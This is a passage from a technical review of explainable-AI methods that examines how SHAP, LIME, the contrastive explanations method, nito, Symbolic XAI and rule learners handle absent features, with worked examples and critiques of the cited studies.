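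They first replaced the top five features with their averages in the training data. But no real shipment has a value such as 0.13 for "destination: Nigeria", so they repeated the test with random draws from the training data. The table shows the average change in the predicted probability, in percentage points.

| Ranking | Features replaced with averages | Features replaced with random draws |
|---|---|---|
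| SHAP | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| LIME | 16.3 | 17.9 |
| Random order | 4.7 | 5.9 |

The two replacements give similar results, so the fractional values do not explain why both methods beat a random order. However, beating a random order is easy, since most of the 47 features barely affect any of the models. Random draws also create shipments with two destinations or none, because the test draws each indicator separately.

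The study provides less evidence about absences than its 41 missing indicators might suggest. It used a version of LIME that reports slopes for standardised features. Like SHAP, this version gives rare features less weight, so the study did not test the version that gives a rare absence its full weight. We would also expect SHAP's small lead over LIME, because the test removes features much as SHAP does. The test seems to use one ranking for each model instead of one for each shipment, so it may provide little evidence about the explanations of single predictions.

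Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, also replaced top features with their averages. Their three classifiers predicted levels of malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features and 253 records. They define fidelity as:

F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top features)| / |f(x)|

Here f(x) is the original prediction, and the paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. By this formula, F is high when removing the top features hardly changes the prediction, yet the paper treats a high F as a sign of a faithful explanation. For the neural network, F was 0.984 for LIME's top three features and 0.839 for SHAP's. Removing LIME's features therefore changed the prediction by only about 1.6%, compared with 16% for SHAP's, but the paper concludes that LIME found features that were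 truly important to the network.

The error also affects the paper's "Trust Score", which averages F with a measure of stability. For the neural network, the score is 0.812 for LIME and 0.729 for SHAP. Replacing F with 1 − F would give about 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP, reversing their order.

This study also found explanations consisting only of zeros. They came from TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, when the XGBoost model was nearly certain of its prediction. A software or numerical fault seems a more likely cause than the one Ralinirina and colleagues give, which is that no feature matters when a model is so confident. Shapley values have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so they could all be zero only if the prediction equalled the average or the model ignored its input.

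### Whether a known classifier would settle it

A correct explanation can still get a poor deletion score. Rahnama calls this the "blame problem". In one example, LIME correctly marks a bird's body as important, and the test blanks it out. The network still predicts a type of bird, so LIME scores poorly, although the fault may lie with the network for giving a confident answer on a damaged picture. Tests that switch an absent feature on have the same problem if they create an input unlike anything in the training data.

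Rahnama therefore prefers to test explanation methods on models simple enough to inspect, while acknowledging that this approach has limits too. Using such models removes doubts about how a strange input affected the model. But for absent features, we still have to decide what the correct explanation is, even when we know the model's complete formula. For x₂ in Classifier 1, the correct importance could be its weight (−0.6), its weight times its value (0), or its weight times its difference from the average (0.012). Ignoring sign, LIME for tables, SHAP with a reference of zeros, and SHAP with the data as the reference give these three values, respectively.

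### Negative weights that come from softmax

A feature can count towards a class inside the network and still lower its probability. Classifiers with several classes usually compute a raw score for each, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax:

probability of class y = exp(o_y) / Σ exp(o_k), summed over all classes k

where o_k is the logit of class k. Suppose there are two classes with logits 2 and 0. The first has a probability of 0.881. A feature then adds 1 to the first logit and 2 to the second, so they become 3 and 2, and the probability of the first class falls to 0.731. An explanation of the probability gives this feature a negative weight, while an explanation of the logit gives it a positive one.

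Cai and colleagues call such a feature a *weak positive contributor*. If it adds ξ_k to the logit of each class k, it lowers the probability of class y although it raises y's logit when:

1 < exp(ξ_y) < average of exp(ξ_k) over the other classes

The average weights each class other than y by its probability before the feature is added, given that the answer isn't y. The condition follows from the odds of y against all other classes. Adding the feature multiplies the numerator of those odds by exp(ξ_y) and the denominator by the average, so the odds fall if the average is larger than exp(ξ_y). In the example, exp(1) is 2.72 and exp(2) is 7.39.

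With more than two classes, a feature can raise the probability of its own class for one input and lower it for another. Suppose the feature adds 1 to the score of its own class, 2 to the score of a second class and 0 to the score of a third. If the second and third classes are equally likely, the average of their exponentiated contributions is (7.39 + 1) / 2 = 4.19. This is more than 2.72, the exponentiated contribution to the feature's own class, so the feature lowers the probability of that class. If the third class is ten times as likely as the second, the weighted average is only 1.58, so the feature raises that probability.

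The effect also applies to absences. In the two-class example, the class's probability is 0.881 when the input lacks the feature and would be 0.731 if the feature were added. LIME for tables would therefore count the absence as evidence *for* the class, even though adding the feature would raise the class's own logit.

Neither description is unfaithful. Cai and colleagues stress that the effect comes from the model, whichever explanation method someone uses. The only mistake would be to conclude from the negative weight that the feature gives the network no evidence for the class. An explanation should therefore state whether it describes the logit or the probability.

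### Opposing evidence in deletion tests

Features that count against a class can also distort faithfulness tests that remove features. Suppose removing "prize" from an email lowers its spam score from 0.8 to 0.3, and also removing "meeting", which counts against spam, raises it to 0.4. A ranking by absolute weight may correctly put both words at the top, but removing both lowers the score less than removing "prize" alone.

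A different problem affects the *remove and retrain* test, or ROAR. It deletes the highest-ranked features from every input in a dataset, retrains the classifier and measures its accuracy. Because the new classifier is trained on inputs with these gaps, it should no longer make errors just because the gaps are unfamiliar. If the explanations found the important features, its accuracy should be low.

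Cai and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients this way, removing 90% of the features. They then reversed the test, keeping the highest-ranked 10% and removing the rest. The table shows the accuracy after retraining.

| Image collection | Random 90% removed | Highest-ranked 90% removed (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked 90% removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 78.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
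| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 63.3% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| STL10 (larger photographs) | 60.2% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

By the standard test, Integrated Gradients did worse than chance on the first two collections and about as well as chance on the third, but it did better than chance on all three by the reversed test.

According to the paper, this happens because the standard test leaves features with negative weights in the images. Suppose a curve occurs in both 3s and 8s, and the network treats it mainly as evidence for an 8. In pictures of an 8, the curve has a positive weight, so the test removes it. In pictures of a 3, it has a negative weight and stays. Only the 3s now contain the curve, so the retrained classifier can use it to recognise them. The test then penalises the explanation for correctly marking the curve as evidence against a 3.

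One remedy is to remove the features with the largest absolute weights. Cai and colleagues did this on MNIST and retrained only the network's last layer. Accuracy fell to 11.4%, about chance for ten digits, compared with 32.9% after random removal. This is good evidence that the negative weights had marked useful information. The reversed test is less conclusive because, if the explanation chooses pixels for a particular class, the positions of the remaining pixels may let the new classifier infer the class.

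### Suppressor variables

A classifier can also need a feature that says nothing about the answer by itself. Suppose a sensor records a signal s plus some noise d, and a second sensor records only the noise:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

Suppose a feature x₁ contains a signal plus noise, and x₂ contains only the noise. A classifier can recover the signal by computing x₁ − x₂, so x₂ gets a weight of −1. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) use this example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* to introduce *suppressor variables*, features that influence a prediction but don't depend on the target. In medicine, a model might detect epilepsy from activity in one brain region and use a probe in an unaffected region to cancel noise. An explanation that highlights both regions could lead a doctor to suspect that the epilepsy affects both.

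They propose a correction called PatternLocal, which starts from a local surrogate such as LIME's. It takes real training cases close to the explained input, computes the surrogate's output for each, and measures how each feature varies with that output:

new weight of feature j = Cov(xⱼ, surrogate output) / Var(surrogate output)

Cov is the covariance and Var is the variance, both weighted towards nearby cases. The full method adds a penalty to keep the result stable. In the sensor example, the output is s and the noise d is independent of s, so x₂ gets a weight of 0 and x₁ gets a weight of 1.

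Gjølbye and colleagues also tried a non-linear problem with three features, where x₃ only cancels the noise in the other two. LIME, KernelSHAP and gradients all gave x₃ substantial weight, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal also did best on a benchmark of artificial images containing simple shapes. But the benchmark counts the shapes' pixels as the correct answer, so an explanation scores well by showing where the signal is, even if the classifier also uses the background.

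The paper claims that PatternLocal stays faithful to the model because it uses the surrogate's output, whereas using the true label would explain the task. This is only partly right. In the sensor example, raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1, so a weight of 0 misdescribes what the classifier computes. The formula can also give weight to a sensor the classifier ignores. A third sensor that recorded s, for example, would get a weight of 1 even if the classifier didn't use it. Conditional Shapley values have a similar problem when they give credit to an unused fever column.

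The original weight of −1 is therefore more faithful, even though it is easy to misread. The absence of a suppressor can also be important evidence. Suppose a blood test is positive if a patient has a certain disease or takes a certain drug. Each applies to 10% of patients, independently of the other. Knowing only that a patient doesn't take the drug leaves the probability of disease at 10%. A positive test raises it to 53%, and a positive test in a patient who doesn't take the drug raises it to 100%. The covariance formula, applied to all patients, would give the drug a weight of zero. But a doctor looking at a positive result would want to know that the patient doesn't take the drug, because that rules out the other explanation.

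## Which explanation methods can say that something is missing?

Several methods can identify something that the input never contained, but an input lacks countless things, so each method must limit which absences it considers. The contrastive explanations method looks for the smallest addition that would change the prediction. Methods for tumour scans focus on the places where a tumour would be most likely, and some rule learners can write conditions such as "not on the blocklist". Symbolic XAI scores logical statements containing "and" and "not", but its "not" refers to features that the explainer removes from the input.

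### The smallest addition that changes the prediction

Cough, cold and fever could mean flu or pneumonia. If the patient has no sputum and no chills, flu is more likely, and doctors call such missing symptoms *pertinent negatives*. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, use the term in their contrastive explanations method (CEM), which explains a prediction in two parts:

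- the *pertinent positive* is a minimal set of features in the input that would produce the same class by themselves;
- the *pertinent negative* is a minimal set of features whose addition would change the class.

A pertinent negative is evidence from a feature's absence. CEM deliberately leaves out evidence against the chosen class, because Dhurandhar and colleagues believe that people who ask why a network chose a class mainly want the evidence for it.

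To find a pertinent negative, CEM searches for an addition δ to the explained input x₀ that minimises:

c · loss + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

loss = max(score of the original class − highest score of any other class, −κ)

The network computes both scores on the altered input x₀ + δ. The loss falls as another class overtakes the original one, and κ sets how large a lead is enough. The next two terms keep the addition small, and the β term also favours changing only a few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds typical inputs. It rebuilds unusual inputs badly, so the last term discourages additions that make the input look unlike real data. The weights c, β and γ set the balance between these terms.

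The search allows only additions, so a pixel in a picture of a digit can get brighter but not darker. CEM takes 1,000 gradient steps for each of nine values of c and keeps the smallest addition that works. This search needs the network's gradients, although Dhurandhar and colleagues describe the classifier as a black box. LIME needs only the network's outputs.

CEM was tested on a network that recognised 99.4% of handwritten digits in MNIST. For one 3, the pertinent positive looked like a 3, and the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5. For a 4, the pertinent negative was a line that would have turned it into a 9. LIME highlighted most of the digits' own strokes and couldn't show either missing line. Using the autoencoder made the added strokes thicker and easier to recognise, although the network was equally confident about the versions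 made without it.

For the door lock (Classifier 2), CEM gives a good explanation. The pertinent positive is B, because the card is valid, and the pertinent negative is A, because adding the card to the blocklist would keep the door shut. Unlike an abductive explanation, the pertinent positive doesn't guarantee the prediction, because CEM assumes that everything outside it is absent.

Classifier 1 gives a score, so CEM needs a threshold to turn the score into a label. Adding x₂ lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, adding x₃ lowers it to 0.6, and adding both lowers it to 0.

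| Label is positive if the score is at least | Pertinent negative |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | x₂ or x₃ |
| 0.4 | x₂ |
| 0.2 | x₂ and x₃ together |

With a threshold of 0.4, the explanation omits x₃, although the classifier uses it. With a threshold of 0.2, adding either feature alone would not change the label, so neither absence is necessary by itself. Dhurandhar and colleagues, however, define a pertinent negative as a factor whose absence is necessary for the classification. CEM also does not account for how rare x₂ is, and neither does LIME for tabular data.

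### When "nothing there" has no obvious value

In a handwritten digit, black pixels mean there is no ink, but colour photographs have no pixel value that means something is absent. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating a typical pixel value, such as the median or mode, as "no signal" and any change from it as an addition.

The suggested rule can give strange results. Suppose bright sky with a value of 200 fills most of a photograph, and the grass below it has a value of 120. Painting a dog with a value of 160 onto the grass moves those pixels closer to the sky's value. Under the rule, this removes signal, so CEM could return a black dog as a pertinent negative but not this one. None of the paper's three datasets contains colour photographs, so the paper does not test the suggestion on them.

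In the paper's brain-scan experiment, a classifier used a table of correlations between 200 brain regions to predict whether a person had autism. This raises a related difficulty, because "absent" here means that a connection could have been stronger, which is a matter of degree. In the five people classified as autistic, the pertinent negatives most often involved the default mode network, a group of regions in which earlier studies had found weak connections in autism. This agreement is weak evidence for CEM, since the experiment covered ten people and the classifier was right only 61% of the time.

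### What experts thought of the missing features

CEM is easier to apply to symbolic features, where 0 already means "no". Dhurandhar and colleagues trained a network to sort a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk, using yes-or-no properties such as whether the vendor had a registered business number. The paper gives these three explanations:

| Predicted risk | Pertinent positive | Pertinent negative |
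|---|---|---|
| Low | vendor is registered with the company and has a business number | vendor is in a high-risk country |
| Medium | vendor is registered, but the commodity is risky | vendor is on a list of forbidden parties |
| High | unusually high spending, a risky commodity and no street address | vendor is registered and has a business number |

An expert agreed that the features missing from the high-risk invoice would have lowered its risk. The medium-risk invoice could have moved to either low or high risk. CEM returned the forbidden-parties list because moving the invoice to high risk took a smaller change. A manager couldn't learn from this explanation why the invoice wasn't *low* risk.

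Experts then judged whether the explanations of 45 randomly chosen invoices, 15 from each class, gave suitable reasons for the classifications. They accepted 94.7% of CEM's pertinent negatives and 90.3% of its pertinent positives. They accepted 88.2% of the positive features from layer-wise relevance propagation and 86.6% of those from LIME. The gap between CEM and LIME on positive features amounts to fewer than two invoices. Since 94.7% of 45 is not a whole number, the figures presumably average several experts' answers.

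People familiar with invoices found the missing features sensible. Dhurandhar and colleagues did not compare these features with anything from the other two methods, because they found no good equivalent there. They also measured only plausibility.

To test faithfulness, they added each pertinent negative to its input and ran the classifier again. The class changed every time, on all three datasets. CEM keeps only additions that change the class, so this result confirms that the search worked but is not an independent test. It also means that adding a pertinent negative always changes the predicted class. Negative attributions don't have this guarantee, so Hesse and colleagues checked theirs by inserting the missing concept into the same images, and the negative values became much stronger.

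### Explaining a scan with no tumour

It is harder to explain why a classifier labels a brain scan "no tumour" than why it labels one "tumour". Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, attribute this to the way explanation tools rank pixels and build an explanation from the highest-ranked ones. A tumour can appear anywhere in the brain, so all pixels matter equally for its absence and none clearly ranks highest. Chockler and Halpern conclude that no existing tool can explain an absence, but this is too strong, since CEM had already done so for digits.

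Masking has a similar weakness. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that hiding parts of an image is a way to locate a tumour, so it is less informative when the classifier found none. For clear scans, the paper instead constructs a counterfactual image, as similar as possible to the original, that the classifier labels as showing a tumour. The doctor can compare the two to see what the clear scan lacked.

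Chockler and Halpern keep to the original scan and use a definition from the theory of actual causality, which studies what caused a particular event. Some pixel values explain the label "no tumour" if they meet three conditions:

- *Sufficiency*: if we give these pixels these values in other images, the label is "no tumour" with a probability of at least β.
- *Necessity*: among images with these values and this label, a share of at least α could be changed to "tumour" by altering a minimal set of pixels that includes at least one of these.
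- *Minimality*: no smaller part of the set meets both conditions.

In the door lock example, β determines whether the explanation mentions the blocklist. A valid card opens the door in 90% of cases, so "the card is valid" is a complete explanation with β = 0.9. With β = 0.95, the explanation also has to include the absence of A. If only 0.1% of cards were on the blocklist, β would have to exceed 0.999 for the explanation to mention the blocklist.

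Tumours are also rare, which makes the definition too easy to satisfy. If 99% of scans are clear, a single pixel in a corner of the brain can pass the sufficiency condition at β = 0.95, because almost any scan with that pixel value is clear. It can pass the necessity condition as well if a tumour could include that pixel. But nobody would accept one pixel as a reason to believe the whole brain is healthy.

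Chockler and Halpern propose two remedies. One is to calculate the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour. This resembles restricting a Shapley reference to patients with fever, which gave the missing rash more credit. The other is to require α and β to be very close to 1. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites, with values that rule out a tumour there.

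Such an explanation could be long, so they also suggest lowering β to keep only the most suspicious regions. This works against the second remedy, because a low β can let the single pixel back in. Their alternative, which seems better, is to consider only images in which the unsuspicious regions are white or another neutral colour, so the explanation has to come from the suspicious ones. Someone still has to decide which regions are suspicious, and a classifier may react badly to large blank areas, as the ResNet did in the masking experiments.

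Knowledge about tumours can shorten the explanation. If every tumour has a certain minimum size, a net of healthy pixels with gaps smaller than that size is enough to rule one out. For example, if a scan has 200 × 200 pixels and every tumour covers a block of at least 12 × 12, a net of every tenth pixel in each direction would touch every possible tumour with only 400 of the 40,000 pixels. However, such a net may explain why the patient has no tumour without explaining the classifier's answer, because the net would be the same even if the classifier relied on a mark from the scanner.

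Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025), in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, turned this approach into a tool called nito. Their definition also comes from actual causality. nito computes an explanation template in advance from the classifier and a dataset, then projects it onto each new scan labelled as clear. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works with commercial systems whose code is secret. Kelly and colleagues tried it on several medical datasets with solid tumours.

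Computing the template in advance saves time when a doctor is waiting for a result, but it also means nito determines most of the explanation before it receives the scan. A radiologist would instead point to the most suspicious spots on this particular scan and explain why they are harmless. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the tool differs from their theoretical definition, so properties that follow from the definition may not hold for nito's output.

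### What "not" means in Symbolic XAI

A single score per feature is awkward for a phrase such as "not bad", where "bad" is negative alone but the two words together are positive. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) scores logical statements, called queries, so a user can ask about both words at once or about one without the other.

The method first divides the classifier's score among all subsets of the features:

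f(x) = Σ μ(L), summed over all subsets L of the features

If the explainer computes the parts by removing features, μ(L) is the score with only the features in L, minus the parts assigned to smaller subsets of L. It measures what the features in L contribute only in combination. A query's score is the sum of μ(L) over the subsets L that satisfy the query.

For example, when a valid card is on the blocklist, the input has both B and A, and the door stays shut. Removing a feature sets it to 0.

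| Features left in the input | Output | μ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | −1 |

Only the subset {B} contains B but not A, so the query "B and not A" scores 1. The query "B and A" scores −1. Together these scores describe the lock correctly, since a valid card opens the door and the blocklist entry cancels that effect. The query "not A" scores 0 + 1 = 1, which is the output after removing A.

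The result is less useful for the card that opened the door, because that card was never on the blocklist. Removing A changes nothing, so μ(B) is 1 and the other parts are 0. The query "B and not A" again scores 1, but so does "B and not blue" for any card that isn't blue, even though colour doesn't affect the lock. The score therefore doesn't show which absences matter. If the feature list contains only what the input has, as it does for words in a text, the user can't write the query.

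Filling in removed features with values from the data would bring the missing blocklist entry back into the explanation as an ordinary feature of the card. The word "not" wouldn't express this absence, because it would mean that the explainer doesn't know whether the card is on the blocklist. For the card that opened the door, the parts are then 0.45 for no features, 0.45 for B, 0.05 for the absence of A, and 0.05 for the two together. Splitting the shared 0.05 equally gives Shapley values of 0.475 for B and 0.075 for the absence of A.

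The method's demonstrations cover text, pictures of faces and chemistry. The computation needed for a full decomposition grows as quickly as it does for exact Shapley values. In the revised version, Schnake, Rezaei Jafaria and colleagues (2025) contrast their framework with rule-based explanations, which they say often either fail to capture faithfully how a model decides or restrict what it can learn.

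### Rules with exceptions

A rule can state an absence more directly than a list of weights can. The lock's behaviour fits in two lines:

- The door opens if the card is valid and is not an exception.
- A card is an exception if it is on the blocklist.

Researchers have used *inductive logic programming* to learn such rules from examples. *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (2019) combines LIME with Aleph, an established system of this kind. LIME identifies the informative superpixels of an image. Aleph receives positive and negative examples of a concept, such as pictures that show a stack of blocks and pictures that don't, along with facts about what each picture contains. It searches for rules that cover as many positive examples as possible while avoiding the negative ones. Even with negative examples, a rule for "stack" may not mention anything absent,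 because listing what a stack has can be enough to exclude every other picture.

*Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME* (2018) gets negated conditions from the way LIME handles tables. Suppose a column can take the values 3, 6 and 7, and 6 and 7 indicate the same class. Plain Aleph would learn one rule for 6 and another for 7. If each value has its own yes-or-no column, LIME's explanation can include the fact that "value = 3" is false, and the rule learner can use the single condition "value ≠ 3" instead.

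The paper compared three systems on ten public datasets: Aleph alone, LIME with Aleph, and LIME-FOLD, which replaces Aleph with a learner that produces general rules and exceptions. LIME with Aleph usually produced fewer rules than Aleph alone, and LIME-FOLD covered the positive examples with even fewer because it could use exceptions. On a kidney dataset, LIME with Aleph had the best F1 score (which reflects both missed cases and false alarms) but needed almost twice as many rules as LIME-FOLD.

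Fewer rules are easier to read, but they don't necessarily match the boosted trees. On one dataset, though, some of plain Aleph's 18 rules used features that the boosted trees rarely used, so LIME-FOLD's rules seem closer to the model there. LIME-FOLD's rules describe the model's behaviour across a dataset, so they are not a local surrogate for one prediction.

LIME-FOLD's exceptions rely on *negation as failure*, which treats a statement as false if the program can't prove it. This suits a blocklist, because a card that isn't listed isn't blocked, but it is dangerous for medical records, where a missing entry for rash would count as "no rash".

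### Choosing among the things an input lacks

None of these methods requires anyone to list absences by hand, but each still draws its candidate absences from some source. An absence outside that source can't appear in the explanation.

| Method | Where its candidates come from | How it chooses | Reported evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | every feature that can increase from its "nothing" value | smallest addition that changes the class | experts judged 45 invoices; tests on digits and brain scans |
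| nito | template computed from the classifier and a dataset | projects the template onto the scan | trials on several tumour datasets |
| Symbolic XAI | features that the explainer can remove | score of each query | demonstrations on text, faces and chemistry |
| LIME-FOLD | columns of the table | few rules that cover the positive examples | number of rules, F1 scores and running times |

CEM's explanation of an invoice could include the missing tax haven only because the company's data had a column for tax havens. With images, CEM can draw a shape that nobody had named, but the reader then has to recognise it.

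The smallest addition makes for a short explanation, but not necessarily the most relevant one. In the hospital example, adding any four of the 495 missing diagnoses would remove the positive label. There are about 2.5 billion such sets, and CEM would return one of them. An autoencoder could favour combinations that occur in real patients, if the hospital had enough data to train it.

Dhurandhar and colleagues conjecture that pertinent negatives are most useful when two classes are similar, as flu and pneumonia are. A microwave differs from an aeroplane in so many ways that a list of everything it lacks would presumably overwhelm the user. Chockler and Halpern write that people find absences difficult to explain, and support their definition by describing how a radiologist might explain one.

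The invoice test comes closest to measuring how people respond to explanations that mention missing features, but its experts only judged whether the reasons were suitable. They did not have to predict what the network would do if a missing feature were added, which would have shown whether they understood the explanation. They also worked with named properties of invoices, so their answers are weak evidence about whether a doctor could interpret a template on a clear scan.
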